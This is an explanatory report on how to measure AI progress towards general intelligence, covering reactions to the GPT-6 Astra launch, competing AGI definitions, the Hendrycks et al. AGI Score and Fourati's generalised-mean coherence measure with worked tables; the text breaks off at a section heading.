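# Measuring how close AI is to general intelligence: by its gaps or by its strengths

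## Why do people looking at the same AI system disagree about how close it is to general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Researchers and companies define it differently, disagreeing about which people the system has to match and on which tasks. They also disagree about how close current systems are to it, and in September 2026 that disagreement became unusually public. On 3 September the American company OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text) that can also operate a computer. Within days, some prominent people in the industry said that AGI had arrived. Others looked at the same model and mostly the same test results and said that it hadn't, or that nobody could tell.

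### What people said about Astra

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves the verdict to users. Android Authority reported that the company has not officially made the claim. Siegler, drawing on a report in The New Stack, quotes Brockman as calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", descriptions that don't set a threshold anyone could test.

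Brockman relied heavily on computer use as evidence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quotes him on how Astra fills out forms and works through spreadsheets and web pages, "often at superhuman speed". He also posted that "arc-agi-3 is now saturated", meaning that Astra's score was so close to the maximum that the test could measure little further improvement. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions.

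Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the processors used to train Astra, went further on 6 September and wrote that "AGI has arrived". The rest of his post, reproduced in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, is about hardware and speed. He mentions that Astra was trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, that it came four years after ChatGPT, and that 400,000 processors are still to come. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) points out that he gave no definition of AGI and no further evidence.

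Huang had said "I think we've achieved AGI" once before, in March, but that time he was responding to a definition from the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had proposed that AGI would be a system able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Huang thought a brief success would meet this definition. "You said a billion," he told Fridman, "and you didn't say forever". He had in mind an app that catches on for a couple of months and then fades. He conceded that the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia were zero percent. It is unclear whether he was still using this rather low standard in September.

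ARC Prize, the non-profit behind ARC-AGI-3, has the most direct evidence because it ran the test on Astra. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it credits the model with "meaningful progress towards generalization" but adds, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Astra scored 99.9% or 62.7%, depending on the harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test). ARC Prize would not call it AGI at either score, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much of the real world has neither. It had already said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

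Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, calls the system "pretty impressive" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He is pleased that it builds explicit symbolic models of the games it plays, which he has recommended for years, but he denies that success on ARC-AGI-3 is proof of AGI. He thinks the key unknown is how robust the new ability is, and he suspects "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks", though he calls all of these views very tentative. He judges progress towards AGI by ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on at the end of 2024. On launch day he knew of no AI that had managed any of them. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that three days later he thought Astra might meet one or two.

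Marcus replied more sharply to Huang, saying that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Forrester, a research firm, makes a similar complaint about Marcus, who had earlier helped to write a definition of AGI but used a different standard for the ten tasks of the bet. It argues that several of the tasks are closer to superintelligence (ability beyond that of any human) than to AGI. The objection seems reasonable, because a machine's failure at a task that hardly any person can do is weak evidence that the machine falls short of people.

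Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, looked instead at easy tasks. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he says, "I'd be amazed if it really has matched all human cognitive capabilities", and confidently predicts that people will find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". In these first reactions, neither Walsh nor Marcus named a task that Astra had tried and failed. Walsh's other point, which doesn't depend on finding such a task, is that ARC-AGI-3 covers only part of what people mean by intelligence, namely fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation.

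Both camps could cite Astra's wider results. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 98% on very hard mathematics but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows that run over many steps and several applications. It also cites the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which found that Astra scored no higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on its overall index, and lower in customer support and in reasoning over long documents. The two camps had little reason to dispute that Astra was good at some things, but they disagreed about how much those things should count and what to make of everything else.

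### The terms of the argument

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. FrontierMath Tier 4, the source of the 98% above, is a benchmark of expert-level mathematics problems, scored by the share a system solves.

Comparing a score like that with human performance requires a *human baseline*, the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and used the median number of actions among the players who finished each level as the baseline for that level.

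A system has a *capability gap* where it scores below the chosen baseline. For example, most adults can arrange for a contractor to decorate a bathroom, but in early 2026 AI systems could not reliably manage jobs like this that take days.

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so a model twice as good would get the same score.

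A *jagged profile*, finally, is a pattern of abilities with some far above and some far below the human level, such as a program that knows more languages than any living person and can't pilot a drone. (Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School, has spoken of "jagged AGI".)

Raw percentages from two benchmarks can make an AI system's abilities look uneven when they may not be, because the scores mostly reflect how hard the task writers made the tasks. Astra scored 98% in mathematics and 41.4% in business workflows, but most people would presumably score close to zero on the mathematics, and without a human baseline for the workflows, we can't tell whether an office worker would do better or worse than 41.4%.

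### What counts as general

Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who brought the term AGI into use in the 2000s, meant it as a contrast with "narrow" AI, such as a program that only plays chess. In that usage, "general" describes the range of things a system can do, not how well it does them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, accepts that such models count as AGI. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he says, and he and Peter Norvig made the same argument in a 2023 essay. Someone who sets no minimum level of skill can conclude that AGI has already arrived, and has very little left to measure.

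Most definitions set a minimum, usually the human level. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to measure range and skill separately. The writer Benjamin Todd explains the scheme in *Do we already have AGI?*, a 2026 review that predates Astra. It has one scale for generality, or how many tasks a system can do, and another for performance, or how well it does each. A bad chess program is low on both. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, was narrow but strong, and GPT-2, an early language model, was perhaps general but weak.

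The DeepMind group then defines levels of performance by comparison with skilled people. A system that matches the 50th percentile of skilled people over a wide range of non-physical tasks is "competent AGI". At the 90th percentile it is "expert AGI", and if it outperforms all humans it is superintelligent. The tasks include metacognitive ones, which involve thinking about one's own thinking, such as planning or judging how sure one is.

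To apply this, a measurer has to list tasks, find people skilled at each, and count the tasks on which the system reaches their median. Comparing the system with skilled people makes a large difference. A language model can easily beat a randomly chosen adult at contract law, but clients want contracts drafted by someone with the skill to do it. The phrase "a wide range" is loose because it has no number attached. Both scales are continuous, and Todd grants that the point at which a system becomes general enough is arbitrary. Where that point is set hardly matters for a system with even abilities, but it can decide whether a system with uneven abilities counts as general.

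Todd quotes a stricter definition from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks. It requires the system to match or beat people at "nearly all of the cognitive things" they do. Measuring progress by this definition means counting the tasks at which the system still does worse than people. A few failures at ordinary tasks could be enough to show that it falls short, however many more successes it has on tasks like those it has already mastered. Walsh's example of the eight-year-old reflects the same approach.

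OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying that definition means counting jobs, or perhaps the wages they pay, and because it says only "most", a system could meet it and still fail at many kinds of work. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. A change in wages could then move the same system nearer to AGI or further from it. Todd reads the definition more strictly than its wording requires, taking it to mean that people would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, and he says this is clearly not so. Although OpenAI defines AGI by economic work, the launch results for Astra left out one of its own benchmarks of such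 work, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*.

ARC Prize's definition differs in kind from these. It defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". By this standard, a machine that could do every existing job would still fail if it had needed a million examples to learn each one. Testers therefore have to give a system something new and record how much experience it needs before it can do it, rather than only check what it already knows how to do. This is why ARC-AGI-3 counts actions. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, makes a similar complaint about present systems in Musser's article. He says a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn better than they do.

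In 2007 Legg and Marcus Hutter characterised intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, with no fixed list of tasks. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus draw on this history to argue that people who infer AGI from benchmark scores have changed the term's meaning without saying so. They say it meant flexibility and transfer to new situations, and that strong performance on well-known tasks is not sufficient evidence of either. However, they wrote in February 2026, and their argument applies less easily to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, because its games were meant to be unfamiliar. ARC Prize itself makes the remaining objection, that unfamiliar puzzles with fixed rules are still only a small part of the unfamiliar situations a system could face.

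### Todd's answer for the systems of early 2026

Todd compared the main definitions of general intelligence with what AI systems could do at the time, and concluded that the systems met none of the prominent definitions. He found that they were superhuman at reading and recalling text, and matched experts on coding tasks of several hours and on scientific questions with known answers. But they were worse than almost all humans at managing anything that took more than a couple of days. They often failed at simple web navigation, and did badly in social situations where someone was working against them, such as running a vending machine while a customer tries to cheat them. They also couldn't judge well how confident to be, or learn from more experience than fitted in their working memory, which he estimated at about a week's worth.

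The DeepMind group had itself placed current systems at "emerging AGI", the level below "competent", and did so again in its 2025 update. Todd also cites a 2025 test of ten abilities, on which GPT-5 scored 57% of the human level.

Todd often hears the objection that the raw intelligence is already there and engineers only need to build the right software around it. He doubts this, because some of the gaps look to him like missing skills. Even if it were true, he says, building that software is a large part of the challenge, and the AGI doesn't exist until someone does it. Astra's results partly support the objection. Its score on the same set of games rose by 37 points when its harness, the software around the model, changed, so the model was evidently more capable than its lower score suggested. Todd would probably answer that the higher score counts because the software now exists, but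 that it isn't evidence about the bathroom.

Parts of his list may be out of date. Web navigation, for example, is what Brockman was advertising in September. By OpenAI's own account, Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, though it still failed more than a quarter of them. The launch claims offer much less evidence about the longer projects, the hostile customers and the learning over months.

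A few months earlier, Brockman had used a standard similar to Todd's. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* describes an interview in which he put OpenAI "70 to 80% there" and said that AGI would still be jagged when it came, but with a "floor" under almost any intellectual task that people do with a computer. A floor depends on a system's worst results, so the two men's methods differ less than their verdicts suggest. However, Brockman's floor covers only computer tasks, and he seems to think that Astra has more or less reached it.

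### Two systems with the same average

An invented example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a test scores each of ten abilities from 0 to 100. System A scores 70 on all ten, while System B scores 100 on seven and 0 on the other three. Both systems average 70, but A's lowest score is 70 and B's is 0.

We can add a human baseline that is the same for every ability, such as 80 for specialists or 60 for ordinary adults.

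| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70 | 70 |
| Lowest score | 70 | 0 |
| Gaps against a baseline of 80 | 10 | 3 |
| Gaps against a baseline of 60 | 0 | 3 |

Compared with specialists, A falls short on every ability by 10 points, while B falls short on only three, but by the full 80 points. Someone who counts gaps will judge B closer to general intelligence, and someone who looks at the largest gap will choose A. Compared with ordinary adults, A has no gaps and B still has the same three.

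Whether A and B count as generally intelligent also depends on both the definition and the human baseline. Suppose each ability represents a tenth of all the tasks that matter. With the baseline at 80, B outperforms people at most tasks, as OpenAI's charter requires, and A outperforms them at none. Neither comes close to outperforming people at "nearly all" tasks, as Hinton's definition requires. With the baseline lowered to 60 and the systems unchanged, both meet the charter's definition, but only A meets Hinton's.

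The best reason for adding up what a system can do is that people can use those abilities now. A firm that needs one of B's seven strengths gets it in full, and can leave the three missing abilities to its staff or to other software. The lowest score doesn't reflect these strengths, since it is 0 for B and would also be 0 for a machine that could do nothing. It would have stayed at 0 while B's developers raised one ability after another from 0 to 100, so anyone who watched only that score would have seen no progress during the years when nearly all of it happened.

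People who start from the gaps can appeal to the word "general". B's seven perfect scores don't show how well it does on the other three abilities, and a long project tends to need many abilities, so a zero in one of them can stop it. Todd gives another reason to care about the last few. An AI whose abilities are narrower than a person's remains a tool that makes its users more productive. One that could do almost everything a person can might act as an independent agent, and would be more like an addition to the workforce, with much larger effects on the economy and the pace of research. If that is the important change, anyone measuring progress needs to know whether the three zeros are still there, which an average of 70 doesn't show.

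## What does an average over many abilities tell us?

The 57% that Todd quoted for GPT-5 comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), probably the most detailed attempt so far to average a system's abilities. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. Its AGI Score measures systems against this definition on a scale from 0 to 100%. Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. His 32 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, Kevin McGrew, a specialist in human intelligence tests, and Gary Marcus. The group published the paper in October 2025 and revised it that December.

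They reason that a list of the abilities that make up general intelligence should come from research on people, because people are the only known example of it.

### A list of abilities from psychology

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. The theory draws on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores go together. For example, people with large vocabularies also tend to know a lot of history, but vocabulary is a weaker predictor of how well they can rotate a shape in their heads. Across many different tests, scores fall into clusters, and psychologists take each cluster to reflect an underlying ability.

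CHC arranges these abilities in three levels. The top level is a single general factor, *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on others. The second level consists of broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and the third consists of narrow ones, such as recalling a list of words. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, count 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this scheme, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). CHC has critics within psychology, and Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to some of them.

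The idea of applying CHC theory to machines is at least a decade old. The survey *AI Evaluation* (2014) roughly matches the usual chapters of an AI textbook, such as reasoning, learning and perception, to CHC's abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues turned the theory into a scorecard with ten abilities. They merged some of the broad abilities (their "speed" draws on three) and left out touch and motor skills because they wanted to measure only mental abilities. They also stretched the theory in places. For example, three of the 100 points are for generating pictures and short videos, which people can imagine, or make with tools, but can't produce directly.

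A harder problem is that CHC describes how abilities go together in people, and they may not go together in the same way in machines. Jolakoski and colleagues explain that Cattell thought people build up knowledge partly by using their reasoning ability to learn. GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, scored 8 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 out of 10 for reasoning, a combination that would be hard to find in a person. Tests for people can be short because someone who manages one memory task can usually manage similar ones. When a machine passes the same task, we can conclude less about how it would do on others like it.

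### Points and pass marks

Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, which Hendrycks and colleagues divide among narrower abilities. General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth 2 points each. One part is science, tested with the American Advanced Placement exams, which secondary-school students take for university credit. A system earns 1 point for the top grade in one of physics, chemistry and biology, 2 points for the top grade in two of them, and nothing more for a third.

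Induction, or finding the rule behind a pattern, is worth 4 points. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out the missing piece of a pattern. The system takes one version in words and one in pictures. On each, it earns nothing below the 50th percentile of human scores, 1 point from the 50th percentile and 2 points from the 90th.

The rules for vision are stricter. Perception is worth 4 points and has five tasks, such as captioning a photograph or noticing that an animation breaks the laws of physics. A system earns 2 points for mastering one task and the other 2 only if it masters all five. To earn the 2 points for visual reasoning, it must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks, one of which involves reading clock faces. A system that scored 79% on the clocks and 100% on the other four benchmarks would get no points for visual reasoning.

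The AGI Score therefore counts the pass marks a system has reached. GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean that it performs, on average, at 57% of the human level, and a 0 for an ability doesn't necessarily mean that it lacks the ability entirely. A system also gains nothing by exceeding a pass mark. Astra's 98% on expert-level mathematics would add nothing to the full 10 points that GPT-5 already had. Once a system has those points, getting better at mathematics can't offset its weaknesses elsewhere.

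Most of the pass marks refer to human performance, but the comparison group varies. The standard for speed is the average well-educated adult, while full marks in induction require matching someone in the top tenth of the population. In one of the memory tests, a system sees 10 to 20 words and must recall at least 90% of them after 48 hours' worth of other experience. Few people could do that after one viewing. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100% describes a highly proficient person, not just anyone with a degree. They publish no totals for actual people, so it's unclear how far below 100% an ordinary graduate would score.

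### From 27% to 57%

They scored GPT-4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2023 and 2025. Each ability below is scored out of 10, and the last column is the difference between the two models' scores.

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | Recognising letters, understanding texts, composing, proofreading | 6 | 10 | 4 |
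| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, inferring what others believe, planning, adapting to a changed rule | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them for days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing stored ideas quickly, without making up facts | 4 | 4 | 0 |
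| Visual processing | Interpreting, generating and reasoning about images and video | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, speaking naturally, judging rhythm and music | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, calculating and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** | **30** |

The December revision gives GPT-5's total as 58% in some places and 57% in others. Its summary table lists 5 points for working memory, but the parts in the detailed table add up to 4. This report uses the detailed table's figures, and the project's website also gives 57%.

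Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points gained. We can also divide the gain by kind of input. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 as unable to handle images or sound. GPT-5 could handle both, at least in part, which earned it 4 points for vision, 6 for hearing and 2 for the parts of working memory that involve images. Those 12 points make up two-fifths of the gain. Most of the other 18 came from doing better at tasks that GPT-4 could at least attempt, such as calculus and proofreading.

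Three abilities didn't gain a point. For retrieval, the unchanged score may hide some progress. Both models got 4 of the 6 points for fluency and none of the 4 for avoiding invented facts. A system earns those 4 points only if it gives false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions on a test called SimpleQA, so a model that cut its rate of false answers from 50% to 6% would still get none of them.

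Hendrycks and colleagues judged, however, that neither model had any appreciable long-term storage ability. In the tests, a system is given material such as a 3,000-word story, a limerick, a made-up cipher or a user's preferred email sign-off, and has to use it in a new session after two days' or a week's worth of other experience. GPT-5 earned none of the 10 points available for long-term storage. The three kinds of memory together account for 22 of the 43 points it lacked, speed for 7 and vision for 6.

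### Who does the grading

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks, give examples, and leave graders to test a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, which is much harder than running a fixed set of questions with an answer key. They name existing benchmarks for many of the tasks, but usually treat a good result as necessary, not sufficient.

They have two main reasons. The first is that companies sometimes train their models on material very similar to a well-known test, which raises the score without improving the ability. A grader can guard against this by rewording the questions or writing new ones. The second is that any one dataset covers only part of the ability it is supposed to measure. A description such as "remember the gist of a story for two days" should still be usable after AI systems have mastered every set of stories that exists today.

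The drawback is that some scores are hard to repeat. Some pass marks require little judgement. To get the first 2 points for speech recognition, for example, a system must get fewer than 5.83% of the words wrong on a standard set of clear recordings. But for natural conversation, the tester talks to the system about a topic of interest and decides whether it paused too long or interrupted too much. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people could arrive at different AGI Scores, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. They don't report how much graders disagree in practice.

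Other choices can also change the total. Keeping the Raven's puzzles private protects them from ending up in training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking those 4 points with the same questions. GPT-5 answered in its "Auto" mode. Thinking time counts against a model in the speed tests, so another setting might have gained points for reasoning and lost them for speed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, says that this definition leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform when someone prompts it.

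So I would not read much into a difference of two or three points between models that different people graded. A 30-point difference is much harder to explain by differences between graders, particularly when 12 of the points depend on whether a model can see or hear.

### Capability contortions

A system that lacks one ability can sometimes compensate with another. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make AI systems look more general than they are.

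Their main example is the context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. A model without long-term memory can still work on a large program if someone gives it all the code each time, along with notes on what happened before. In the scorecard's terms, the model is using working memory in place of long-term storage. This takes a lot of computing power, and too much material can overload the model's attention. They also argue that this workaround fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest that a proper long-term memory might be an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's internal settings as it gains experience.

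The other example is search. A model that often makes up facts will do better if it can look them up first, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, this hides two weaknesses. The model still can't reliably reach what it learned in training, and it still has no lasting memory of its own dealings with a particular user or project. For this reason, graders have to switch off search when they test for invented facts and for long-term storage. (They may leave it on for questions about current affairs.)

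It's fair to object that people also use notebooks and search engines, and nobody considers them less intelligent for it. An employer will mostly care whether the work gets done. The objection is strong where the workaround is reliable, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a workaround can achieve. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains that the standard harness let the model choose what notes to keep. The other harness, with which Astra got its near-perfect score, also preserved the model's internal reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

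But those games don't test whether a system remembers anything the following week. Forrester calls Astra a "barely competent" AGI but says that its learning "dies with the run". Unlike GPT-5, a person with a notebook can also remember a good deal without it. How much this difference matters depends on the job, and a tally that excludes the workaround can't measure it.

### A 90% system with amnesia

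A future model that earned every point except the 10 for long-term storage would score 90%. It could pass the exams, follow a film and hold a conversation, but it would start each new session knowing nothing of the last one. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this case and warn that the total could mislead, because this form of amnesia would severely limit what the system could do. They recommend publishing the system's *cognitive profile*, its scores on each of the ten abilities, along with the total.

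A system that lost one point on each ability would also score 90%, but its faults might be ones few users would notice, such as judging rhythm poorly or being slow with a mouse.

The warning does not fit well with how they built the score. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, but they add up points, so a missing part means a loss of at most 10%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* points out that in people, a severe deficiency in one area usually impairs the whole, and it proposes stricter ways to combine the same ten scores.

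### Other weights

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the ten abilities equal weight, 10% each, because they didn't want to assume that any of them matters more than the others in a machine, though they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Reasoning tests predict people's results on other tests well, but this may not be true of AI systems, so reasoning gets no extra weight.

The calculation is a weighted average:

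Total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀

Here each *s* is the percentage of available points the system earned on one ability, and each *w* is that ability's share of the total weight. With every *w* at 0.1, GPT-5 gets 57%.

Weighting ten items equally still gives more total weight to whatever the list divides most finely. Three of the ten (general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) are largely learned at school, and another three are kinds of memory. One could reasonably put the ten into five groups and give each group 20%.

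| Group | GPT-5's points | Share earned | Contribution at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| School learning (three abilities) | 29 of 30 | 96.7% | 19.3 |
| Reasoning | 7 of 10 | 70% | 14.0 |
| Memory (three abilities) | 8 of 30 | 26.7% | 5.3 |
| Sight and hearing | 10 of 20 | 50% | 10.0 |
| Speed | 3 of 10 | 30% | 6.0 |
| **Total** | | | **54.7** |

GPT-5's total falls only slightly, to about 55%, because the grouping reduces the weight of both its best and its worst abilities. GPT-4's total falls from 27% to 22%. A different division changes GPT-5's total more, raising it to 68% if school learning gets half the weight and the other seven abilities share the rest. This division loosely follows Cattell's distinction between acquired knowledge and other mental powers.

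Adding physical abilities back would change the average again. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also takes its abilities from CHC, but its measure of generality gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability. A program that scored 0 on that half could not score above 50% overall, however well it reasoned.

GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on each of the ten abilities, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The remaining distance to AGI is much less certain. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, take the result to suggest that AI is "already halfway to AGI", and Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, has forecast when AI will earn the missing points. But a point for keeping a beat and a point for planning may differ in how much effort they take to earn, or in how useful they are.

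The choice of abilities matters as well as their weights, and Google DeepMind has drawn up a different list of ten. Planning is worth one point in the AGI Score, and its tests involve problems such as fitting three cities into a 14-day trip or stacking blocks in the right order. Managing the contractor who decorates the bathroom would draw on many of the ten abilities, but no item tests a project like that from start to finish. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not trying to predict which jobs AI will automate. Todd doubts that even a score of 100% would be enough for AGI.

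### The missing scores for 2026

On 19 August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Nobody seems to have published an AGI Score for a newer model, including Astra. The 57% therefore describes a model from 2025, and quoting it as the current state of AI would be a mistake.

Newer models would probably earn some of the points that GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 got 0 out of 1 for adaptation, which Hendrycks and colleagues test with a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. They describe this as related to ARC-AGI-3, so Astra would have a good chance of earning that point. Todd expected GPT-5.4, with suitable software around it, to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but he didn't work out a score. Before awarding any of the 10 points for storage, a grader would have to decide whether to count such software, which is the question about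 contortions again.

Launch results can't fill in the rest of the profile, because developers rarely report how well a model keeps a rhythm or remembers a limerick after two days. According to Diario TI, when the AGI Society reviewed Astra, it separated the abilities that had been measured directly, those with only estimates or results from earlier systems, and those for which it found no comparable tests. Scoring an ability in the last group as 0 would treat a missing test as a failure and make Astra look further from AGI than anyone has shown it to be.

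## Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

*Compensability* is the degree to which a scoring rule lets a high score on one ability make up for a low score on another. Hendrycks and colleagues add up points, so GPT-5's full marks in mathematics offset its 0 for long-term memory storage. Their pass marks limit compensability, but within that limit every point counts equally.

Fares Fourati, a researcher at the Saudi university KAUST, thinks this is the wrong rule for general intelligence. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, he argues for "coherent sufficiency", or adequate competence in every essential ability. He scores the same ten abilities with a formula that lowers a system's score when its abilities are uneven.

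### From the average to the lowest score

The formula is the *generalised mean*, a family of averages with one setting, p. To calculate it, we raise each score to the power p, average the results, and then undo the power:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Each *s* is the score on one ability and *n* is the number of abilities. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula would divide by zero at p = 0, so mathematicians use the geometric mean there, which is the value the result approaches as p approaches 0. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score, however high the other scores are.

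Suppose a system scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another.

| Setting | Name | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | Ordinary (arithmetic) mean | (90 + 10) / 2 | 50 |
| p = 0 | Geometric mean | √(90 × 10) | 30 |
| p = −1 | Harmonic mean | 2 / (1/90 + 1/10) | 18 |
| p → −∞ | Minimum | The lower score | 10 |

A system that scored 50 on both abilities would get 50 in every row.

Each setting changes how much a gain in one ability can make up for a loss in another. With the ordinary mean, gaining 10 points on one ability makes up for losing 10 on another. With the geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another. The harmonic mean works like average speed. A car that covers half its route at 90 km/h and the other half at 10 km/h averages 18 km/h, because it spends most of its travel time on the slow half.

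Fourati doesn't want to use the minimum, since it changes only when the weakest ability improves, and he finds the harmonic mean too harsh on uneven systems. He therefore calculates the generalised mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. On a graph of the score against p, this is the area under the curve divided by 2, the width of the range. These are his figures for the two models:

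| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| p = 0 | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| p = −1 | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the curve | 7% | 24% |

He used an earlier version of the ten scores, which put GPT-5's total at 58% instead of 57%. GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI by the ordinary average, but less than a quarter of the way by his summary score. However, the summary score more than tripled between the two models, while the ordinary average about doubled. A strict score can therefore make AGI look further away and also make progress look faster.

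### What to put in place of a zero

A single score of 0 makes the harmonic mean impossible to calculate and the geometric mean 0, however good the other nine scores are. To avoid this, Fourati replaces any zero with a tiny positive number, a "floor", but his results depend heavily on its size.

GPT-5's revised scores, as percentages of the points available, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The 0 is for long-term storage. Changing only that score affects the averages as follows.

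| Long-term storage | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's summary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, replaced by one millionth of full marks | 57 | 15 | 0 | 23 |
| 0, replaced by one hundredth of full marks | 57 | 39 | 9 | 36 |
| 10 | 58 | 49 | 37 | 48 |
| 30 | 60 | 54 | 49 | 54 |

The first two rows describe the same model with the same test results, but the geometric mean rises from 15 to 39 because of an unmeasured number that Fourati had to choose. That 24-point rise is larger than the 15 points GPT-5 would then gain by raising its storage score from 1% to 30%, which would be a real improvement in memory.

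Even the size of his floor is somewhat unclear. His formula uses scores from 0 to 100 and sets the floor at 0.000001, which, taken literally, is a millionth of a percentage point. The geometric mean of the earlier scores would then be about 10. His table gives 16, which fits a floor of a millionth of full marks, or 0.0001 on that scale.

He describes the floor as the smallest competence a test could detect. This is a sensible idea, but it doesn't justify a floor of one millionth. GPT-5's results on the ten abilities are given in whole points out of ten, so the smallest score above zero is one point, or 10%. A floor of half a point would be easier to defend and would give a geometric mean of 45.

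The 30% in the last row comes from Fourati, who used it for a possible successor to GPT-5. He concludes that modest progress on the weakest ability can greatly improve a system's coherence. But most of the gain here comes from raising the storage score above zero. With his floor, the first point for storage would raise the geometric mean from 15 to 49, and the next two points would add only 6.

The problem gets worse when he applies the geometric mean within each ability. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning falls to 5%, entirely because it got 0 on the card-sorting task and half marks for induction. With a floor of one hundredth, the score would be 35%. By the same method, a person with excellent hearing who couldn't keep a beat would get 6% for auditory processing. Dividing abilities more finely makes it more likely that everyone has a zero somewhere.

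### The hardest test counts most

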